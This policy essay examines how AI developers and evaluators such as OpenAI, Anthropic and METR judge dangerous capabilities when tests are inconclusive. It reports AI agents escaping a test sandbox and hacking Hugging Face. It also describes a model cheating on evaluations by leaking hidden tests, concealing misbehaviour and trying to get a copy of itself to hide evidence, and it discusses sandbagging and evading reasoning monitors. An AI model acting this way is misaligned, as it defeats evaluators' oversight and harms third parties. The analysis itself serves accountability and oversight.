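In July 2026 OpenAI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off their safety filters to get an accurate result. The harm caused by this attempt to estimate capabilities is a stronger argument for more secure test environments than for leaving estimates out. Developers may still cite the danger of testing as another reason to omit an estimate.

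The attack revived the February dispute. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean ...*, quoted Johnston as saying the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now". The agents had reportedly worked independently for days. Because they ran on newer models, the attack does not prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it does show that a judgement based on missing evidence may not hold for long. Less than six months after OpenAI reported no sign of long-range autonomy in one model, its later models displayed it outside the company's control.

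Critics also asked whether the models had reached Critical, the higher level in OpenAI's framework. A model is Critical if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The framework then requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Calvin thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the definition. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if it did not, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

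Johnston agreed that a plain reading pointed to Critical, but he acknowledged that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. The flaws used against Hugging Face might not have included the most severe kind, such as those that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models were Critical, but said it would publish a technical report after its review.

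SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. KQED concluded that OpenAI did not have to report this one, because nobody had died or been injured and because KQED read the law as excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. The text leaves some room to disagree, since it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The exclusion is for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", while OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. The state would still have to show that the agents had used deception against OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

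### From High to Critical with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI soon faced the same decision at the higher level, Critical. On 7 August 2026, it said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI called Astra its first model at the Critical level, and it began a limited release two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI restricted the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

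In February, OpenAI had considered its doubt about GPT-5.3-Codex enough to classify the model as High at release. With Astra, more than three weeks passed between the public statement of doubt and the Critical classification, although OpenAI tightened some controls in the meantime. The delay matters because a Critical classification burdens a developer more. It can stop a product's development, while a High classification adds safeguards. Developers therefore have the most reason to wait for firmer evidence when a wrong guess would do the most damage.

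OpenAI also decides when the halt ends. It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold until 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical classification. Restarting the run would not violate the framework if OpenAI had by then specified the necessary safeguards and security controls. But the framework lets OpenAI judge whether it had done so, just as it let the company's own experts judge long-range autonomy.

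### Enforcement up to December 2026

Attorney General Bonta acted on the Hugging Face attack, and his case rests mainly on laws other than SB 53. He opened a formal investigation, then served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of September. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. Bonta sued on 16 November.

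The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law on its title page, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an insecure environment, misled the public about its safeguards and failed to comply with its own internal policies. He also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The accusation about internal policies resembles the Midas Project's, and the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, so the state could also try to rely on a breach of SB 53.

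The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta is seeking only $2,500 per violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53, but he also wants the court to order monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that he wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he considers risky. An order to change how a company tests its models could affect it far more than a $1 million fine.

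The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. If Bonta is right, the information exists and a court can order OpenAI to produce it. A subpoena could not have produced the measurement at issue in the February dispute, which OpenAI said it could not yet make.

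By December 2026 Bonta had announced no action under SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex. His office refuses to discuss investigations, so his silence is not evidence that OpenAI complied or that a case is coming. No court or regulator had publicly decided whether proxy tests and the judgement of a company's own experts are enough to treat a capability as absent.

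## Anthropic's use of expert judgement when tests stopped giving clear answers

When OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy, its own experts decided that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had a similar problem even with capabilities it can test for, because its newer models pass most of the tests. The company used to rule out a dangerous capability when a model scored low, but a high score usually doesn't show whether the model has the capability, so Anthropic has turned to precaution, staff surveys and its researchers' judgement.

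### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under ASL-2, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protected the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 required defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. A model needed ASL-3 if it had reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was far enough below one.

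Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to get the stronger safeguards, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains. Anthropic said at the time that it did not yet know whether the model needed them, and might remove them if further tests showed that it did not.

One of the tests behind this decision was an uplift study. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten contractors up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, and the group with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the group without it. In its *System card* (2025) for the model, Anthropic concluded from this and other tests that it could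 not rule out that the model would provide the degree of help ASL-3 was meant to guard against.

The study was so small that one or two unusually good plans could have changed the result, and a good plan on paper is only a proxy for success in a laboratory. Anthropic's rule required evidence of safety, so these weaknesses counted in favour of stronger safeguards. If the rule had required proof of danger, Anthropic could have used them to justify weaker safeguards. The drawback of the stronger safeguards was that the new filters would sometimes block legitimate questions.

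OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.3-Codex nine months later. But a precautionary classification only settles the question for one level. Anthropic still had to rule out that Opus 4 needed the safeguards of the next level, ASL-4. It said it had done so, but this also becomes harder as models improve.

### Staff surveys in place of a test

The policy also had a threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company worries about this capability because a model that does research could speed up the development of more dangerous models. By November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the company's tests of research skills were close to saturated, so it asked its staff to judge whether the model had reached the threshold.

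For its *System Card* (2025) on Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 of its heaviest users of Claude for coding. They reported that the model multiplied their productivity by a median of two and an average of more than three. None thought the model could replace a junior researcher.

Anthropic surveyed 16 people for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. It reported that none believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. Five had at first given answers that suggested otherwise. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

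The follow-up may have corrected real misunderstandings, but it could only move the result in one direction, because Anthropic did not contact the other 11, some of whom may also have misread the question. The sample was also small. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of staff and none had said yes, up to about 17% of all staff could still hold the opposite view, at 95% confidence. And even if all staff agreed, they could be wrong about what a model will be able to do with software that nobody has written yet.

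Anthropic also used a staff survey in its Risk Report of February 2026 to support its argument that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research.

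METR had reason to distrust what people say about their own productivity. In an experiment it ran in 2025, 16 experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. Afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with them. Models have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown may be out of date. The gap between the programmers' estimates and METR's measurements is still a reason not to use a survey as the main evidence.

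METR also objected that Anthropic's argument concerned full automation, while AI could greatly accelerate research even if people still did part of it. This objection became more important during 2026, and METR repeated it in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. The review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had developed by then. In February, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already written in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 but that its process for such decisions was "breaking down".

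### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic assessed acceleration as well as replacement. It wrote that the model was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers. It also said that the model did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI, which it sets at a factor of two.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public Risk Report in August said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out how close it was to the threshold. This was a redaction, because Anthropic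 had an estimate and a view of its uncertainty. Publishing "roughly two" would have revealed few secrets.

In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic again found no sustained twofold speed-up caused by AI. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the card put the speed-up at at least 1.5 times. That range includes two, so the finding again depended on how Anthropic's experts weighed the uncertainty.

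METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning. The two judgements are compatible because a warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger, but they mean that Anthropic may have missed its own early warning.

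For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators internal data and access to staff, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The public figures differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

| What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Staff members' estimates of their own productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times |
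| Growth of benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with the rate before | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement of the pace of progress on well-specified tasks | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |

The first figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the figure was double what staff had given a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

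Individual productivity could rise twelvefold while the overall pace of progress only doubles. For example, if AI makes 55% of the work needed to produce a better model 12 times faster but doesn't speed up the other 45%, such as waiting for training runs, the whole process takes about half as long (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.5). A survey of individual productivity therefore cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold for the company's overall progress, even if every answer is accurate.

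The result also depends on how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. On that estimate, if the pace had doubled, AI alone would have sped up the work 1.8 times, which is still under the threshold of two. The total speed-up would have to reach 2.25 times for AI's contribution to reach the threshold. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. When the total is this close to two, the share attributed to AI can determine whether the company reports crossing the threshold, and outsiders cannot check that share from published data.

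Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied that AI was speeding up research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis that included where it stood against its policy. His uncertainty is reasonable given the range in the table. But in 2025 Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards when the company could not show that a model was well below a threshold, and nobody could have called these results well below two.

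### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic had begun to publish another measure in September. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June, had argued that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this requires evidence from inside companies. Researchers at Georgetown University had made a similar point in January in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which called the existing evidence insufficient and noted that almost all of it came from what companies chose to release.

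Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

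Anthropic's own models made the ratings. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that the company sampled 20% of its activity each week in July and that an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. Having people read that much work would be very expensive, but Claude was judging how much it had contributed itself, and a model may misjudge its own role in the same way each time. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work.

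A fairly small error would change the result considerably. If Claude recognised every task it had led but also counted one in eight of the other tasks as its own, the true share would be about 15%. The trend is harder to explain this way, because a constant error of one in eight would have put the index at 12% or more in February, when it was below 1%. If Anthropic used the same method in both months, most of the rise must have come from a change in the work or in how it looked to the rater.

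With little work, Anthropic could reduce the doubt about the share by having people rate a random 400 of the 15,000 tasks without seeing Claude's answers. This would estimate the share to within about four percentage points. The independent evaluators that Anthropic plans to embed in the company could do the rating. Until someone does, the index is good evidence that Claude's role is growing quickly, but weak evidence that the share is 26% rather than 15% or 35%.

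Even a perfect rating would not show whether the company has crossed the research threshold, because the index measures who does the work and the threshold concerns how fast research progresses. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without speeding up progress much, if those tasks were never what delayed the next model. It could also double the pace of progress while people still led every task.

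### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with existing weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Anthropic can therefore say that a model is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards without saying that it has reached the highest level of concern.

Anthropic no longer tries to show that its best models are below CB-1. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had probably crossed that threshold because it could provide "specific, actionable information" useful even to experts. Anthropic also treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but not CB-2 capabilities.

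MCNAIR, an organisation that reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, describes the CB-2 threshold as the ability to let a well-resourced team design and deploy a novel weapon without the extremely specialised expertise needed to do so. Anthropic concluded from automated tests and tests run by people that Mythos 5.1 could not replace that expertise. For Mythos Preview, it had cited weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement.

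This is a substantive reason, and specialists can test it by watching how a model handles a difficult research problem. But it has become weaker. In the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called its finding on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" and wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The difference between "significantly help" and "replace the expertise" is one of degree, and Anthropic has no score that marks the boundary.

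MCNAIR also notes that the finding depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. To its knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 was an RNA sequence design task that Anthropic introduced in May with Claude Opus 4.8. Tests with experts are more realistic, but few people are qualified to take part, and an expert's impression of a model is hard for others to reproduce.

### A valid test that takes too long

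When Anthropic announced version 3 of its policy in February 2026, it explained why biological risk had become hard to assess. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies could provide better evidence, but more powerful models were available by the time researchers finished them. Anthropic was therefore claiming that a valid method existed but was too slow.

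A trial published in the same month can be used to check this claim. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. Both attempted laboratory tasks that together represent the process of building a virus from its genetic code. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025. The main measure was how many people completed the core steps of the process. In the group with AI, 5.2% did (about four people), compared with 6.6% in the group without it (about five).

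The difference is far too small to show that AI hindered anyone. Hong and colleagues also pooled the separate tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. This estimate deserves less weight than the main measure because the researchers added the analysis after seeing the data.

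The trial supports Anthropic's complaint about time. The laboratory work took place in the summer of 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 between those dates and Opus 4.6 in the month of publication. A null result for mid-2025 models is weak evidence about whether the newer models could help a novice.

But much of the delay came after the experiment. The participants worked for about two months, and a developer that ran such a trial could see the results months before a journal article or preprint appeared. It could also start the trial with an early version of a model while training continued. Two months is still long for a company that releases a new model every few weeks, though the company sets that schedule.

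The trial's size was at least as big a problem as its speed. When only 6.6% of people succeed without help, researchers need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 13.2%. That is around four times as many participants as Hong and colleagues had. A larger trial would cost more, but it need not take four times as long, because participants could work at the same time. Researchers would also need fewer participants if they chose a main outcome that more novices achieve, such as progress through the individual steps.

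The slowness of trials is therefore a fair reason for not having a trial of the newest model on its release day, but a poor reason for not running any. Repeated trials would show whether the help that models give in a real laboratory grows as fast as their test scores. An estimate for last year's model, together with evidence of how much the new one has improved, is also better than no estimate. However, trials with novices would mainly inform judgements about CB-1, and they cannot show whether a model can replace a specialist in designing a novel weapon.

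### What version 3 of the policy requires

Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, puts less weight on whether a model has crossed each threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic must publish regular Risk Reports covering all its models. When a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, the company must also discuss how the model affects the previous report's conclusions. If tests cannot show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, Anthropic can therefore base its assessment on other evidence, including the judgement of its staff.

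Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new version. It saturated many of the company's tests, and Anthropic concluded from a series of judgement calls that catastrophic risks remained low.

This approach suits the evidence better than a forced yes or no. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is more informative than "below two", and a Risk Report can cover safeguards and likely attackers as well as capability. The disadvantage is that doubt has a less definite consequence. The rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4 required it to strengthen its safeguards if it could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold. An overall assessment lets it weigh the same doubt against other considerations and continue.

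Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, raised this concern when he spoke to TIME about the new version in February. He approved of the emphasis on public reports, but warned that without firm thresholds danger might increase gradually and never reach a point that set off an alarm. Anthropic's statements about AI research that year fit his description. In February, none of its 16 respondents thought the model could soon replace a junior researcher. By August, the company privately considered it plausible that AI had doubled the pace of research, and in September it still reported no sustained doubling. Each statement was defensible by itself, and Anthropic did not say in any of them that it had crossed the threshold.

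Critics also objected that version 3 weakened Anthropic's response to dangers it did find. The company had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Crossing a threshold therefore matters less, because it may not oblige the company to stop.

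Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to make binding commitments alone while competitors raced ahead. If Anthropic stopped and less careful developers did not, the world might be no safer. This is a serious argument against pausing, but it does not justify being vague about measurements. Anthropic could report that it had probably crossed a threshold and explain in the same document why it would continue.

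McCandlish made a different argument about the evidence that Anthropic withheld from METR's public report. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR. That is a plausible reason to hide the methods behind the acceleration, but a less convincing one for hiding how close the company's own estimate was to its threshold, since a competitor learns almost nothing useful from the difference between "less than two" and "roughly two". METR could tell readers that it disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, but Anthropic still decided whether the threshold had been reached.

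## METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, five months before it challenged Anthropic's view of the research threshold, METR reported that it had tried and failed to measure how long a software task OpenAI's new model GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The model cheated so often that the result depended on how METR scored the cheating. METR published three figures, explained why they differed and wrote that it considered none of them robust, although it could have left the estimate out and given an honest reason.

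### How the 50% time horizon works

METR's best-known measure of what a model can do alone is the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the time people typically take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the model itself may finish in only a few minutes.

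METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation arrives at the figure:

1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from quality checks.
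2. METR connects the model to software that gives it tools, and adjusts this software on a small set of practice tasks.
3. The model attempts each task in a larger set six times, which makes about 1,000 runs.
4. Automated searches and staff flag runs in which the model may have cheated. Several people review these and correct the scores.
5. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%.

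The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

Results on individual tasks vary a lot around this smooth curve. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

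The tasks are also tidier than most work. A computer can score them, and they require no knowledge of an existing project, so METR compares a two-hour task with two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer. METR's research found that models do worse on messier tasks. The horizon is a proxy for the abilities that worry METR, such as automating AI research or acting outside human control, and does not measure the probability of any harm.

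### Three results from one set of runs

METR (2026) started with its usual method, which counts a run with cheating as a failure, and then tried two others:

| How METR treated runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

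METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

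An invented example shows how much the scoring matters. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task six times. It solves the task honestly twice, fails honestly once and cheats three times. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the testers discard those runs and 83% if cheating counts as success. The testers would conclude that the model usually fails at 20-hour tasks under the first rule, and that it usually succeeds under the other two.

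METR has so few long tasks like this one that a handful can move the whole estimate. When it discarded the runs with cheating, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval for this method extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

Each method has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure probably understates Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives Sol the same credit for stealing an answer as for doing the work. Discarding the cheating runs assumes that Sol would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. If Sol had never cheated, its estimate on the same tasks would probably have been between 11.3 hours and the figure of over 270 hours.

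METR thinks its prompts and the wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator might therefore narrow the range by fixing the bugs, stating the rules more clearly and repeating the affected runs.

### What readers could still conclude

The figures support a rough lower limit of five hours, which is where the interval from the most cautious method starts. That is longer than the 2 hours 42 minutes METR estimated in November 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, on an older and smaller set of tasks.

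The three figures do not support an upper limit, so METR based one on Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that Sol was not significantly better at software and research tasks than the best existing models. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. METR thus estimated Sol's capabilities in words, without a usable number.

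This evidence is weaker than a successful test. OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, and a long-term trend cannot reveal a model that breaks it, which is one of the main reasons to run a test. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The cheating was also a finding in itself. METR reported in June that Sol concealed misbehaviour, and that OpenAI had described the model trying to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. Readers would have learned none of this if METR had only written that technical problems prevented a measurement. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because OpenAI would then probably notice worse tendencies too. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved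 less, since that model might only have learned to hide it. The next month, agents running partly on Sol attacked Hugging Face, and METR later investigated the incident.

### When the tasks are too short

METR had reached another limit of its method in May, when it measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR put the model's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in the set were 16 hours or longer. METR noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

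The interval starts at 8.5 hours, so "at least" does not mean that METR could be 95% confident the horizon was longer than 16 hours. The lower figure, 8.5 hours, is the better one for a reader who wants a number that the model very probably exceeds.

Six attempts at each of the five longest tasks would produce 30 results, but these may contain little more information than five, because a model often passes or fails the same task every time, as GPT-5 did. A single task can therefore change the success rate on these five tasks by about 20 percentage points.

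METR had a similar problem measuring Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for that model and reports METR's warning that the measurement was "extremely noisy". Testers can find the limit of a model's ability only if it fails at enough tasks, and the best models now solve some of the hardest ones. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts Sol's 11.3 hours roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview, but the intervals for the three models overlap so much that this ranking is little more than a guess.

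METR has since added longer tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any of the old ones, and others are more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

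The longer tasks address the problem METR had with Mythos Preview, but they don't stop a model from cheating. Cheating is harder on open-ended tasks when people judge the answers instead of an automatic scorer, though human judgement is slower and may be hard for other researchers to reproduce.

### Alternatives to leaving the estimate out

An evaluator that cannot defend a single figure can publish a lower bound, as METR did for Mythos Preview, or several figures with the assumption behind each, as it did for Sol. It can also compare the model with an earlier one. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a time horizon of 75 to 350 minutes and called the model a low-risk, incremental improvement. It had already assessed GPT-5 and concluded that small improvements on it were unlikely to create a danger from automated research or models copying themselves.

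Comparisons between models are useful because some errors cancel out. If METR overestimates how long people need for every task by 30%, it overestimates every model's horizon by the same proportion, and the ratio between two models' horizons is still right. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human times affect the results. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

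Comparisons between time horizons are less reliable across a wide range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models. A model therefore needs to improve much less to raise its time horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Testers can also calculate an upper bound when a model fails every time. If its chance of success is p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails all n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

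p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 25.9% after 10 failed attempts, 4.9% after 60 and 1.0% after 300. A developer whose model has failed all ten attempts at a dangerous task can say only that the model probably succeeds less than about a quarter of the time.

The same reasoning gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/n) when a model succeeds in all n attempts. The UK AI Security Institute had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra attack a simulated company network 12 times, and it broke in every time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its success rate on that network is therefore probably at least 78%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but if it also had 12, its success rate could still be as high as 22%.

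Even a very low bound may not be reassuring if an attacker can cheaply try again. At a success rate of 1%, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 300 attempts at that price would cost about $50,000, which many criminal groups could afford. The same success rate would matter less if the first failed attempt alerted the victim.

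The formula accounts only for chance variation and assumes that the testers elicited the model's full ability, which they often fail to do. When testers gave GPT-4 Turbo poor supporting software, for example, more attempts would only have made them more confident in a figure that was far too low. The institute therefore said that its results showed the models' minimum capabilities.

Sandbagging is an even bigger problem. A model that wants to fail can fail 300 times, however capable it is. Suppose there is a probability s that it deliberately fails the whole test. The chance of seeing nothing but failures is then

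s + (1 − s)(1 − p)^n,

which can never be lower than s. If s is 5% or more, the 95% upper bound is 100% after any number of failures, so the test rules out nothing.

Testers therefore need separate evidence that the model tried. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. Such checks may be getting less reliable. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

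### The case against publishing a poor number

Some critics think that a bad estimate can do more harm than none. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR gives models unrealistic tasks and compares them with a very small and biased sample of people. He says the chart lends "a sheen of rigor" to a story that many experts already accept. A figure such as 11.3 hours can look precise even when its interval runs from 5 to 40 hours.

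People often drop the warnings when they repeat a number. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises much of METR's original paper but says that METR's own blog and tweets left out the paper's careful qualifications. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists cite the chart as proof that human-level AI is close, while others cite it as proof of a coming catastrophe, but the chart does not measure either. The Indian Express's longer version of the article adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the highest score, which gives developers a reason to prefer a flattering number to an accurate one.

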